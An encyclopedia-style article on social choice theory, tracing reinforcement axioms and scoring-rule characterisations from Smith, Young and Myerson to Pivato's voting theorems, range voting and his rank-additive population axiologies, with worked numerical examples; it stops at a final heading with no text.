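# Pivato's variable-population voting rules and what they imply for population ethics

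## Voting when the number of voters can change, 1973 to 1995

Marcus Pivato's paper "Variable-population voting rules" belongs to social choice theory, the study of methods for turning many people's preferences or judgements into one collective decision. Pivato circulated it as a working paper in 2011 and published it in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* in 2013. He considers elections in which the number of voters is not fixed in advance, and asks which voting rules stay consistent when two electorates merge. He proves that such rules must assign numbers to each vote, add them up, and choose the outcome from the totals.

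Population ethics, a branch of moral philosophy, faces a similar problem. It compares possible worlds that may differ in how many people live and how well they live. One family of answers also uses addition, with each life contributing some amount of value to a total. Several axioms about merging electorates in voting theory resemble axioms about adding people to a world in population ethics, but the abstract of Pivato's 2013 paper contains no conclusion about population ethics. Whether the mathematics applies to both fields depends on exactly what the voting theorems assume, and voting theorists had introduced most of those assumptions by 1995.

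### Profiles, scores and merged districts

In these theorems, an election has a finite set of alternatives, such as candidates or policies, and a finite set of votes that a voter may cast. A vote could be a ranking of the alternatives, a single name, or a set of ticks on a ballot. Ballots are anonymous, so the result can depend only on how many voters cast each kind of vote. A profile α lists these counts, and α(v) is the number of voters who cast the vote v. If two separate electorates have profiles α and β, combining them means adding their counts to get the profile α+β. A voting rule F assigns to every profile α, whatever its size, a non-empty set F(α) of winners, which has more than one member if there is a tie.

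In a scoring rule, each vote v gives each alternative i a score Sᵢ(v), and the alternatives with the highest total, Σᵥ α(v)Sᵢ(v), win. Under plurality voting, each voter gives one point to one alternative, while under approval voting, each voter can give one point each to as many alternatives as they like. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks the alternatives, and the one in last place gets 0 points, the next one up gets 1, and so on.

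Now suppose two districts vote separately, and some alternatives win in both. It seems natural that the two districts voting together should choose exactly those alternatives. Voting theorists call this condition reinforcement:

if F(α) and F(β) share a member, then F(α+β) = F(α)∩F(β).

So the shared winners must still win, and nothing that lost in either district may join them. Instant-runoff voting violates this. Under that rule the candidate with the fewest first places drops out, and each of that candidate's votes passes to the voter's next choice, until someone has a majority. Take two districts of 16 voters each:

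| Ranking | District 1 | District 2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A>B>C | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B>A>C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C>B>A | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| C>A>B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B>C>A | 0 | 7 | 7 |

In district 1, B has only four first places and drops out. Those four votes pass to A, who beats C by 9 to 7. In district 2, C has only four first places and drops out, and those votes also pass to A, who beats B by 9 to 7. A therefore wins both districts. But when the districts are combined, A has 10 first places against 11 each for B and C, so A drops out and B beats C by 21 to 11. A survived the first round in each district only because a different rival had fewer first places there.

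B wins both districts and the union under the Borda count. In district 1, B has 20 points, and A and C have 14 each. In district 2, B has 19, A has 14 and C has 15. The totals in the union are therefore 39 for B, 28 for A and 29 for C. Under any scoring rule, a candidate who wins both districts also wins the union, because each candidate's total in the union is the sum of their two district totals.

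Researchers disagree about how much the instant-runoff failure matters in practice. Plassmann and Tideman estimate its probability at about 0.02% in electorates of at least 1,000 voters. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) reports much larger probabilities. It attributes the difference to method, since randomly splitting the ballots of real elections would most likely produce similarly small figures.

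### From rankings to arbitrary votes

Adding up scores guarantees reinforcement, and the mathematician John H. Smith examined whether any other method does. His paper *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (1973) differed from earlier work mainly in requiring a procedure that works for every size of electorate. Smith's procedures turn individual rankings into a collective ranking, with ties allowed. He set two requirements: if each of two bodies of voters prefers A to B, the combined body must too, and the procedure must treat all candidates alike. Any such procedure is a point system, possibly a generalised one in which some points are infinitesimally small beside others. To exclude the infinitesimals, Smith added an "Archimedean" property, which says roughly that a large enough body of voters with given preferences can outweigh any body of fixed size. He also observed that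 using points to eliminate candidates round by round violates the first requirement.

H. P. Young reached a parallel result in *Social choice scoring functions* (1975) for rules that select only a set of winners. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) restate it in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*: among anonymous and neutral rules that satisfy a continuity condition much like Smith's, the scoring rules are exactly those that satisfy reinforcement. Without the continuity condition, rules that break ties with a further scoring rule also qualify.

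Smith and Young both assumed that a vote is a ranking. Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, pointed out that this excludes approval voting, where two people with the same ranking can sincerely vote differently. For example, one voter might value three alternatives at 1, 0.1 and 0, and another might value them at 1, 0.9 and 0. If every pair of alternatives is equally likely to be in a close race, the first voter does best to approve only the favourite, and the second does best to approve the top two, even though they rank the alternatives identically.

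Myerson therefore let the set of votes be any finite set at all and kept three axioms. Reinforcement is one. Overwhelming majority is Myerson's name for the Archimedean or continuity condition: for any profiles α and β there is a number N such that, for every n greater than N,

F(nα+β) ⊆ F(α).

In other words, with enough copies of the α voters, the β voters cannot overturn the α voters' choice and can at most select among alternatives that the α voters left tied. Myerson's example of a rule that fails this test breaks ties by a second count, and Pivato's later theorems allow such rules. The remaining axiom, neutrality, requires every relabelling of the alternatives to have a matching relabelling of the votes under which the rule works just as before.

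Myerson proved that every voting rule satisfying these three axioms is a scoring rule. Every scoring rule satisfies reinforcement and overwhelming majority, but some violate neutrality, such as a rule that counts votes for one candidate √2 times as much as votes for another.

The central step of the proof is geometrical. It uses all the differences β−α, where β is a profile at which alternative j alone wins and α is a profile at which alternative i alone wins, with i and j fixed. Each difference is a point in a space with one dimension for each kind of vote. No weighted average of these points can be zero. If one were, whole-number weights would also give zero, because the profiles consist of whole numbers. Some batch of profiles at which j alone wins would then have the same sum as a batch at which i alone wins. By reinforcement, j would be the only winner at that sum, and so would i, which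 is impossible.

So zero lies outside the convex region filled by the differences, and some hyperplane (a flat surface in any number of dimensions) through zero has the whole region on one side. The direction perpendicular to this hyperplane gives each kind of vote v a number sᵢⱼ(v), which measures how far v counts for j against i. Myerson then uses overwhelming majority to show that j is among the winners if and only if the total Σᵥ α(v)sᵢⱼ(v) is not negative for every rival i.

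### Balances that do not come from scores

A rule of that form is a balance rule; Myerson speaks of "bilateral balance" functions. To reach it Myerson needs only reinforcement, overwhelming majority and the assumption that each alternative wins alone at some profile. Every scoring rule is a balance rule, since one can set sᵢⱼ(v) = Sⱼ(v) − Sᵢ(v). But some balance rules are not scoring rules, and Myerson constructed one with four alternatives and three possible votes, red, yellow and blue:

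| Balance of | Red vote | Yellow vote | Blue vote | One vote of each colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 against 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 against 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 against 1 | −1 | −9 | 23 | 13 |
| 4 against 2 | 23 | −1 | −9 | 13 |
| 4 against 3 | −9 | 23 | −1 | 13 |

With one vote of each colour, alternative 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each by a margin of 1. Alternative 4 wins because it beats each of these three by a margin of 13. If the first three were the only alternatives, there would be no winner.

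No set of scores would always pick the same winners. Alternatives 1 and 2 tie for the win whenever there are twice as many blue votes as red and more than five times as many yellow votes as red. Any scores would have to reproduce those ties, so the difference between the scores of 1 and 2 would have to be a positive multiple of the balance in the table. The same holds for the other two pairs. With one vote of each colour, 1 would then need a higher total than 2, 2 a higher total than 3, and 3 a higher total than 1, which is impossible.

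Because of the cycle, a group's decision to turn out can have odd effects. If the other voters cast 1 red and 100 blue votes, adding a bloc of nine voters, three of each colour, changes the winner from 3 to 2. If the others cast 100 yellow votes and 1 blue, the same bloc changes the winner from 2 to 1, and if they cast 100 red and 1 yellow, from 1 to 3. Myerson proposed an axiom that forbids this pattern and suggested that it might replace neutrality, but he did not know whether it was enough to guarantee a scoring rule.

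Neutrality rules out circles among the balances by guaranteeing ties. Together with the other two axioms, it ensures that for any set of alternatives there is a profile at which exactly those alternatives win and every kind of vote occurs, unless the rule always elects everything. Suppose three balances could run in a circle. Take a profile at which the three alternatives tie, copy it many times, and shift the counts slightly in the direction of the circle. By overwhelming majority, the winner must be one of the three. But each of them now loses to another, so none can win, although a voting rule must always name a winner. The argument fails in the red, yellow and blue example because 1, 2 and 3 never all win once anybody has voted. Having excluded circles, Myerson could rescale the balances into differences of scores.

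### The candidate who beats every rival

The main objection to reinforcement rests on a principle of the Marquis de Condorcet, who held in the eighteenth century that a candidate who beats every other in head-to-head majority votes ought to be elected. There may be no such candidate, since a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. A rule that elects the head-to-head winner whenever there is one is called a Condorcet extension. In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, Young and Levenglick (1977) proved that with three or more candidates, no rule for choosing winners can satisfy both Condorcet's principle and reinforcement.

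An example with nine voters shows why. Among the first six, two rank A>B>C, two rank B>C>A and two rank C>A>B. A Condorcet extension must elect somebody from these rankings, and we can label the candidates so that A is among the winners. Of the other three voters, two rank A>C>B and one ranks C>A>B, so A is their head-to-head winner. By reinforcement, A should win among all nine. But in the combined electorate C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so C must win under Condorcet's principle.

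Brandt and colleagues showed that, with exactly three candidates, every Condorcet extension violates reinforcement once there are eight voters. They found this with a SAT solver, a program that tests whether a large set of logical conditions can hold together, and wrote out a proof by hand for rules that ignore voters' identities. With seven voters, a Condorcet extension can satisfy reinforcement, though the one they built breaks ties by an intricate table of points and does not treat the candidates alike. If the rule must be anonymous and neutral, as in Myerson's theorem, the conflict already arises with five voters. Suppose two voters rank A>B>C and the other three rank B>A>C, B>C>A and C>A>B respectively. A beats both rivals by 3 to 2, but A and B each have two first places, two second places and one third, so any scoring rule based on rankings gives them equal totals.

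A defender of reinforcement can also use the nine-voter example to support it. The six voters in the double circle are balanced, with every candidate in every position twice, so a neutral rule has to call their vote a three-way tie. The defender can argue that adding them should therefore not unseat A. Saari (1999) goes further and calls the Condorcet winner a seriously flawed standard for judging voting rules. Risse answered Saari in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*. A supporter of Condorcet can reply that four of those six voters prefer C to A, as does a majority of five to four in the merged electorate. The two sides disagree about whether a circle of preferences carries no information or still contains three pairwise majorities, and the theorems are compatible with both views.

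Reinforcement also has a strategic defence. Myerson considers a bloc of voters choosing between two ways to vote, one of which may be abstaining. His "nonreversal" condition requires that if switching from one to the other can help j against i in one electorate, the same switch never helps i against j in another. Reinforcement implies nonreversal, and the converse holds if all alternatives tie when nobody votes. Any neutral Condorcet extension therefore violates nonreversal, as does instant-runoff voting in the two districts above. If the 16 voters of district 1 are the whole electorate, their votes change the result from a tie among all alternatives to a victory for A. If they vote alongside district 2, the same 16 ballots change the winner from A to B. Such voters cannot tell whom they are helping unless they know how everybody else will vote.

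Young and Levenglick also found that reinforcement is compatible with Condorcet's principle if a rule outputs whole rankings and reinforcement applies to those rankings. Together with neutrality, the two conditions essentially single out Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. But this version of reinforcement covers fewer mergers. If two committees agree on their first choice but order the remaining candidates differently, they have no collective ranking in common, so the condition does not apply and the merged committee may put someone else first.

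## Pivato's theorems on merging electorates, 2011 to 2016

Myerson's theorem assumes overwhelming majority and finite sets of alternatives and votes. Pivato's *Variable-population voting rules* (working paper 2011, published 2013) drops these assumptions. It allows any set of alternatives and any set of votes, with no structure on either, and otherwise keeps Myerson's set-up.

Pivato proves that such a rule satisfies reinforcement if and only if it is a balance rule. If it also satisfies a form of neutrality, it satisfies reinforcement if and only if it is a scoring rule. The scores need not be real numbers, but they must belong to a linearly ordered abelian group, or ordered group for short. This is a set whose elements one can add, subtract and rank, and where adding the same element to two others never changes their ranking. The integers and the real numbers are ordered groups. Some others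 contain positive elements so small that no finite number of copies adds up to some larger element.

### Scores that are not real numbers

Myerson's example of a rule that violates overwhelming majority shows why real numbers are not enough. Each ballot lists two alternatives in order. The alternative with the most first places wins, and ties go to the tied alternative with the most second places. Write (i,k) for a ballot with i first and k second. Suppose one voter casts (i,k) and another casts (j,i). Then i and j have one first place each, and i wins because it also has a second place. Now take n copies of these two ballots and add a single ballot (j,k). Alternative j has n+1 first places and i has n, so j wins, however large n is.

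Suppose real-valued scores could reproduce this. The ballots (i,k) and (j,i) together elect i alone, so their scores must put i ahead of j by some amount d > 0. The extra ballot (j,k) puts j ahead of i by a fixed amount c. With n copies of the pair, i has the higher total once n > c/d, yet the rule still elects j. This happens however small d is, because enough copies of any positive real number add up to more than any other real number.

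Pairs of numbers avoid the problem. Suppose a first place is worth (1,0) and a second place (0,1). Pairs are added entry by entry and ranked by their first entries, with second entries breaking ties. The totals are then (n,n) for i and (n+1,0) for j, so j wins for every n. These pairs form an ordered group, so adding the same pair to two others preserves their order. For example, (1,0) ranks above (0,5), and after adding (2,3) to both, (3,3) still ranks above (2,8). No number of second places can make up for one first place. In *Approval-Based Scoring Rules*, Endriss (2025) calls such rules lexicographic and describes them as compositions of several simple scoring rules.

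One can reconstruct from Myerson's proof why scores like these appear, though this sketch is not Pivato's own argument. The differences between wins for j and wins for i all lie on one side of Myerson's hyperplane, except that some may lie in the hyperplane itself. Myerson used overwhelming majority to settle those borderline cases. Without it, one can repeat the step inside the hyperplane, then inside the smaller hyperplane that results, and so on. Each round gives every kind of vote one more number. If there are finitely many kinds of vote, the process ends with a finite list of numbers for each, which the rule compares entry by entry. In the tie-breaking example, the first round counts first places and the second counts second places. With infinitely many kinds of vote, a finite list may not be enough, so it makes sense to state the theorem for ordered groups in general.

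The working paper also discusses the sense in which a rule's balances or scores are unique. They can always be changed in some ways without affecting the winners. For real-valued scores, Endriss and Fioravanti (2024) explain in *Voting with Partial Orders* that one can multiply all scores by the same positive number, or add the same constant to every alternative's score on one kind of ballot. Scores that are pairs of numbers allow further changes. In the tie-breaking rule, one could add each alternative's number of first places to its number of second places before comparing the second entries. The winners would stay the same because the second entries matter only between alternatives with equally many first places.

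### Formal utilitarian voting and range voting

In *Formal utilitarianism and range voting*, Pivato (2014) again uses overwhelming majority, here to characterise two specific rules. In formal utilitarian voting, each voter gives each alternative any number they like, and the alternative with the highest total wins. Range voting is the same except that the numbers must lie between 0 and 1. The other conditions are anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and two new ones, "maximal expressiveness" and the absence of "minority overrides".

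The web page *Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting* informally defines expressiveness and minority overrides. One rule is at least as expressive as another if it allows every vote the other allows and gives the same result when all voters use only those votes. For instance, range voting is at least as expressive as approval voting because range voters can restrict themselves to scores of 0 and 1. A rule admits minority overrides if a single voter can always change the outcome.

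Formal utilitarian voting does allow them. Suppose 1,000 voters each give A one point and B none. One more voter can elect B by giving it 1,001 points and A none. Under range voting, that voter can give B at most one point, so A wins by 1,000 to 1.

This override is compatible with overwhelming majority, which guarantees only that enough copies of the majority will outweigh a fixed set of minority ballots. If another thousand people vote like the first thousand, A has 2,000 points and beats B, which has 1,001. But a voter who knows the size of the majority can still choose a number large enough to outweigh it.

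A short argument, again a reconstruction, makes the characterisation of range voting plausible. Overwhelming majority excludes infinitely small scores, so suppose that the scores are real numbers. Shifting all the scores on a ballot by the same amount never affects the winners, so we can also assume that the lowest score on each ballot is 0. If the highest scores have no upper limit, a voter can always find a ballot large enough to wipe out the leader's advantage, and the rule admits minority overrides. If there is a limit, dividing all scores by it puts them between 0 and 1, so every vote corresponds to some range ballot, and range voting is the rule that allows all of these ballots.

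In *Voting with Evaluations*, Macé (2015) derives range voting without merging electorates. In a single electorate of at least three voters, every voter grades every candidate from 0 to 1, and the rule ranks the candidates by comparing their lists of grades. The central axiom, separability, requires that if a voter gives two candidates the same grade, the level of that grade does not affect which of them ranks higher.

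Majority judgment, which compares median grades, violates separability. Suppose one voter grades P "good" and Q "very good", and another grades P "poor" and Q "very poor". If a third voter calls both candidates excellent, the medians are "good" for P and "very good" for Q, so Q ranks higher. If the third voter rejects both, the medians are "poor" for P and "very poor" for Q, so P ranks higher.

Reinforcement implies separability, but not the other way round. Macé gives a rule for two voters and four grades that satisfies separability, although no way of assigning values to the grades and adding them up could reproduce it. Suppose three districts use this rule to compare P and Q:

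| District | Grades for P | Grades for Q | Higher-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 2 | Q |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 | Q |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 | Q |

By reinforcement, Q should also beat P in the union. But in the union each candidate has one 1, two 2s, two 3s and one 4, so a rule that ignores voters' names must rank them as equal. This contradiction does not appear with a single electorate of two voters.

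Macé proves that, on the scale from 0 to 1, any rule that satisfies separability, anonymity, continuity and a condition that higher grades always help must assign each grade a value by some continuous increasing function and add up the values. For the value to equal the grade itself, Macé needs two more conditions. Candidates who tie must still tie after everyone multiplies all grades by the same factor below 1, and after everyone replaces each grade g by 1−g. Adding up the squares of the grades fails the second condition. Grades of 0.6 and 0.8 from two voters tie with grades of 1 and 0, since both sets of squares add up to 1, but after the replacement, 0.4 and 0.2 do not tie with 0 and 1.

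Pivato's characterisation does not separate these rules. As Macé observes, it determines range voting only up to an equivalence class, which corresponds to all the rules that add up values of grades. The axioms determine which contributions voters can make to a candidate's total, but not what the numbers on the ballot mean. If votes are arbitrary signals, it makes no difference whether a voter contributes 0.25 by writing 0.25, or by writing 0.5 under a rule that squares the numbers.

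### Whether the totals measure welfare

The word "formal" in "formal utilitarian voting" matters because utilitarians want to maximise people's total welfare, whereas the scores in these theorems come purely from which alternatives win. Suppose 60 voters would each gain 1 unit of welfare if A won rather than B, and 40 voters would each gain 10 units if B won. Range voters who use the whole scale from 0 to 1 give 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other. A therefore wins by 60 to 40, although B's victory would give its supporters 400 units of welfare in total and A's would give its supporters only 60.

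Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, examines when such distortions cancel out in a large electorate. Each voter i has a utility function uᵢ, which gives every alternative a number, and a positive constant cᵢ that converts these numbers into welfare comparable between people. A social planner wants the alternative a with the highest average welfare, (1/I)Σᵢ cᵢuᵢ(a), where I is the number of voters. (The same people are affected whichever alternative wins, so maximising the total would give the same answer.) But the planner does not know the constants and sees each voter's utilities only with errors, so the best available method is to average the reports and pick the highest. Pivato assumes that:

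- the constants cᵢ are independent random variables with mean 1 and variance at most σ_c²;
- the errors about each alternative are independent between voters, with mean 0 and variance at most σ_ε², and are also independent of the constants;
- for each alternative, the average of the voters' squared utilities is less than M².

The probability that the planner's choice comes within any chosen distance δ of the best possible average welfare then approaches 1 as the electorate grows. Pivato calculates that the chance of a larger shortfall is below p once there are at least 8(M²σ_c² + σ_ε²)/(pδ²) voters. With M = 5, σ_c² = 1, σ_ε² = 5, δ = 0.2 and p = 0.01, this threshold is 600,000 voters. Utilities in this example lie between −9 and 9, so a shortfall of 0.2 is about 1.1% of the range.

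Pivato (2016), in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, applies the same approach to range voting and other voting rules. For range voting, he rescales each voter's utilities so that the worst alternative gets 0 and the best gets 1. The constant cᵢ then measures how much the voter has at stake. Voters report their rescaled utilities with errors that average out. The sufficient number of voters is now 4|A|(σ_c² + σ_ε²)/(pδ²), where |A| is the number of alternatives. The factor |A|, which the 2013 formula lacks, appears because the errors must be small for all alternatives at once. In the earlier example, the 2016 reasoning still gives 600,000 voters for two alternatives, but 3 million for ten.

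The result depends heavily on the condition that every cᵢ has mean 1. In the 2013 theorem this condition restricts nothing, because uᵢ can include a voter's expected stake. On the range-voting scale, every uᵢ already runs from 0 to 1, so the condition rules out cases where the supporters of one alternative have systematically more at stake than the supporters of another. The example with 60 and 40 voters is such a case, and A would still win if the electorate were a million times larger. The errors must also be independent. If a false rumour misleads most voters about the same alternative, a larger electorate will not correct the mistake.

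Pivato needs stronger assumptions for approval voting, where ballots contain less information. In one model, all voters' utilities for all alternatives are independent draws from a single distribution, and voters approve every alternative whose utility exceeds a personal threshold. Pivato concedes that this model ignores known facts about voters, such as that business owners tend to favour low taxes. Another model allows any pattern of approvals, however correlated, but assumes that utilities for approved alternatives all come from one distribution and utilities for the rest come from another with a lower mean. In either model, if the constants behave as before and the best alternative has a clear lead in average welfare, approval voting selects it with probability approaching 1.

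For ranking-based rules, *Statistical utilitarianism* allows any collection of rankings. It assigns each voter utilities by drawing numbers from a distribution and sorting them to match the voter's ranking. The best score for each rank is the average of the numbers assigned to that rank. With three alternatives and a symmetric distribution, this gives the Borda count. With seven alternatives and a normal distribution, the top four scores are 1, 0.56, 0.26 and 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with evenly spaced Borda scores of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

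Condorcet extensions violate reinforcement, but Pivato shows that they can still maximise welfare. He considers electorates in which the mean and median preference between any two alternatives favour the same one. The median determines which alternative a majority prefers, and the mean determines which produces more welfare, so there is always a Condorcet winner, which Condorcet extensions select, and it maximises welfare. Large electorates almost always meet this condition if, for example, each voter's utilities are an independent draw from a multivariate normal distribution in which no two alternatives have the same mean.

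All these results assume honest voting. Pivato notes that, in a model of large electorates by Núñez and Laslier, each range voter does best to give only scores of 0 or 1, which turns range voting into approval voting. He also cites joint work with Núñez on a partly random rule. In a large enough electorate, this rule very probably selects the same winner as range voting, and honesty is the best strategy for almost everyone.

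### Partial rankings and unrestricted ballots

Endriss and Fioravanti later studied a kind of ballot that Pivato's general set-up includes, in which voters may compare only some of the alternatives. In their example, a user ranks Instagram above Facebook and Facebook above TikTok, and Gmail above Yahoo, but does not compare Uber with anything. Instagram, Gmail and Uber are all top alternatives, since the user ranks nothing above them. One extension of plurality voting gives each top alternative one point. Another gives each as many points as it has alternatives below it, so Instagram gets 2, Gmail 1 and Uber 0. Both rules add up scores and therefore satisfy reinforcement, and both become ordinary plurality voting when everyone submits a full ranking. Endriss and Fioravanti look for further axioms to distinguish between such rules.

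Ceron and Gonzalez, in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, allow any set of ballots, even an infinite one, and compare one of their axioms with Pivato's ban on minority overrides. That ban essentially requires at least one profile at which an additional voter cannot change the outcome alone. Ceron and Gonzalez's axiom requires that, at every profile, at least one existing winner still wins when a voter joins. The tie-breaking rule fails this test because one extra ballot replaces i with j. Range voting also fails it. If the only voter gives A 0.5 and B 0, a newcomer who gives B 1 and A 0 makes B the sole winner. Under approval voting, every winner is at least one point ahead of every loser, so one more ballot can at most bring a loser into a tie.

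Together with reinforcement and equal treatment of candidates and voters, this condition characterises what Ceron and Gonzalez call endorsement rules. Such a rule translates every ballot, whatever its form, into a list of endorsed candidates and elects whoever has the most endorsements. Plurality and approval voting are both endorsement rules. Ceron and Gonzalez single out approval voting by adding two conditions. Any given ballot can be cancelled by some other ballot, leaving all candidates tied, and a voter who can endorse a set of candidates can also endorse any smaller set of them.

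## Pivato's rankings of populations of different sizes, 2018 to 2020, and later replies

In Pivato's voting theorems, the alternatives stay the same while the electorate varies. His later work, in population ethics, compares possible worlds with different populations. A ranking of such worlds is called a population axiology. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that most authors describe a world by listing the people in it and assigning a number to each person's lifetime welfare. Zero usually marks the point at which a life becomes worth living.

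Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of these numbers. It leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very good lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. For example, a billion people at welfare 100 have a lower total than 101 billion at welfare 1. Average utilitarianism avoids this but leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add people whose lives are. If ten people live at 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding ten people at 5 lowers it to 7.5.

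Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a constant c from each person's welfare before adding. If c is 2, each life at 1 lowers the total by 1, so no number of such lives can outweigh a population of very good ones. But each life at 2.1 raises the total by 0.1, so enough of those lives can outweigh it. Greaves calls this the Weak Repugnant Conclusion. It is easier to accept if c is high, but a high c makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse. Even with c at 2, adding one person at −1 counts as better than adding ten people at 1, because it lowers the total by 3 rather than 10.

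### Adding up welfare by rank

Pivato's *Rank-additive population axiology* (2018) introduced a family of rules that add up welfare but let each person's rank, from best off to worst off, affect how much their welfare counts. *Economic Theory* published the revised version, *Rank-additive population ethics* (2019), which uses two ways of describing a world.

In the possibilist framework, everyone who could ever exist has a welfare level, and people who never exist have a level of zero. A life at exactly zero therefore makes no difference. The value of a world x is

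W(x) = Σₙ φₙ⁺(xₙ⁺) + Σₙ φₙ⁻(xₙ⁻),

where xₙ⁺ is the nth highest positive welfare level and xₙ⁻ is the nth lowest negative one. Each φ is a continuous, increasing function that equals 0 at 0. The formula counts positive levels from the top and negative levels from the bottom because infinitely many possible people at zero lie in between. Happiness and suffering can therefore follow different rules. Pivato mentions the intuition that the trillionth life barely worth living adds less good than the first, whereas the trillionth life of terrible suffering adds just as much evil as the first.

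In the actualist framework, only people who exist have a place in the order, which now runs from worst off to best off. The value of a world with N people is

W(x) = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φ_N(x_N),

where xₙ is the nth lowest welfare level. Here a person at zero takes up a place and moves everyone better off to the next one, which can change the value of the world.

Pivato proves that a possibilist ranking has the first form if and only if it satisfies four axioms:

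- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which welfare level.
- Continuity: small changes in welfare cause only small changes in how a world ranks among worlds of the same size.
- Pareto: raising someone's welfare without lowering anyone else's makes a world better.
- Separability: if some people have the same welfare and the same place in the order in two worlds, the comparison depends only on the others.

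Pivato first holds the number of places fixed. By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, the ranking near any given world adds up one function for each place. Pivato joins these local sums into a single sum, then shows that the functions for a small population are also the first few functions for a larger one.

The actualist theorem needs a stronger condition than Separability. Under this condition, if raising the third-worst-off person from 1 to 2 is exactly as good as raising the fifth-worst-off from 6 to 8 in one world, the two changes are equally good in every world where both are possible, whatever its size. Pivato also assumes that for every N, some world with N people is exactly as good as an empty one.

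### Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on

In the simplest examples, the first person's welfare has a weight of 1/2, the second's 1/4, the third's 1/8, and so on. Counting from the best off gives a version of geometrism, a possibilist rule the philosopher Theodore Sider described in 1991. Geometrism counts lives below zero separately, starting with the worst. Counting from the worst off gives an actualist rule of a kind the economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber characterised in 2014.

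| Welfare levels | Best-off first | Worst-off first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Any number of people at 1 | below 1 | below 1 |
| 10 and 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 and 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 6, 6 and −1 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 6, 6 and ten people at 0.1 | 4.52 | 0.10 |

Both rules avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, since one person at 10 scores more than any number of people at 1. Each further life at 1 adds only half as much as the one before, unlike identical ballots under a scoring rule, which all add the same amount. In general, a possibilist rule of Pivato's kind avoids the Repugnant Conclusion exactly when, for some positive welfare level r, the infinite sum φ₁⁺(r) + φ₂⁺(r) + … is lower than the value of some possible world. For an actualist rule, the corresponding sum must be finite.

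Counting from the best off has the drawback that making welfare more equal makes things worse. Moving 4 units of welfare from a person at 10 to a person at 2 lowers the score from 5.5 to 4.5. Sider knew this and, as Greaves notes, offered geometrism only as a counterexample to a claim about what such theories must imply.

If counting starts from the worst off, the same transfer raises the score from 3.5 to 4.5. This rule also limits how large a loss small gains can justify. If the worst-off person loses 1 and everyone else gains 0.1, the loss lowers the score by 0.5 and the gains raise it by less than 0.05, however many people receive them. Larger gains can justify the loss, since a gain of 2 for each of the next two people raises the score by 0.75.

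But this rule leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding one life at −1 to the pair at 6 gives a score of 1.75, while adding ten lives at 0.1 gives only about 0.10, because the ten new people get the ten largest weights, leaving the original pair with the eleventh and twelfth. Adding any life below 4.5 makes this world worse.

Possibilist rules never lead to the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding a life above zero always raises the value of a world and adding one below zero always lowers it. But Pivato shows that no possibilist rule can both avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and always favour equality. Later places belong to worse-off people, so a rule that favours equality must give a welfare level at least as much value in a later place as in an earlier one. The terms φₙ⁺(r) then never shrink, so their sum is infinite.

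His solution favours equality only among people whose welfare is outside a range just above zero. In one example, the nth best-off person, with welfare r, contributes r·ln(1 + 1/n²) if r is at most 1, and ln(r + 1/n²) if r is higher. Any number of people at 1 score less than 1.31, while one person at 3 scores about 1.39. Two people at 6 score 3.78, more than the 3.21 for people at 10 and 2. Within the range just above zero, the rule still favours inequality, since people at 1 and 0.2 score 0.74 and two people at 0.6 score 0.55. The rule also implies something close to the Weak Repugnant Conclusion, because each life at 1.1 adds at least ln 1.1, or about 0.095, so enough of them outweigh any population.

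### People whom a choice does not affect

Existence independence requires that adding the same unaffected people to two worlds does not change their ranking. For instance, it seems absurd for present policy to depend on how well Euclid lived. Total and critical-level utilitarianism satisfy this axiom, and a 2025 theorem shows that, together with other conditions, it leads to rules that add up a value for each life.

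Most rank-additive rules violate it. Counting from the best off with the weights above, two people at 3 score 2.25, and one person at 4 scores 2, so the first world ranks higher. If we add a person at 3.2 to both worlds, the first scores 2.725 and the second 2.8, which reverses the ranking. The added person moves both people at 3 down a rank, which halves their contribution, but the person at 4 stays first. Separability does not prevent this, because it covers only people who have the same rank in both worlds.

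Pivato considers five responses. The first is to leave out everyone our decisions cannot affect, such as the inhabitants of a space colony that lost contact with Earth long ago. But contact might resume, and evaluating the two populations together can reverse the ranking. Suppose the colonists are choosing between two people at 3 and one at 4, and people on Earth are choosing between one person at 3.3 and one at 3.2. The first option is better in each place, but when the two places are combined, the first option scores 2.775 and the second scores 2.8. In elections, reinforcement rules out this kind of reversal.

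Another response is to leave out people who have died, but then the ranking of two policies could switch when somebody dies. If we include everyone whose welfare we know or can predict, an archaeological discovery about an ancient empire could change which policy is best today. Counting only people who live after a fixed date avoids these problems, but the date is arbitrary and the welfare of people in the far future remains unknown.

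Pivato prefers to count everyone and treat unknown lives like any other uncertainty, by assigning probabilities and maximising expected value. The result depends less on those probabilities if an extra unit of welfare counts almost equally in different places. In his logarithmic example, raising someone's welfare from 5 to 6 adds about 0.182 in both 100th and 10,000th place. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the same increase would add 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as much in 100th place as in 10,000th. Near-equal weighting reduces the violation of existence independence but doesn't remove it, and the functions for different places must still differ greatly near zero if the rule is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

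### Lives that hardly count

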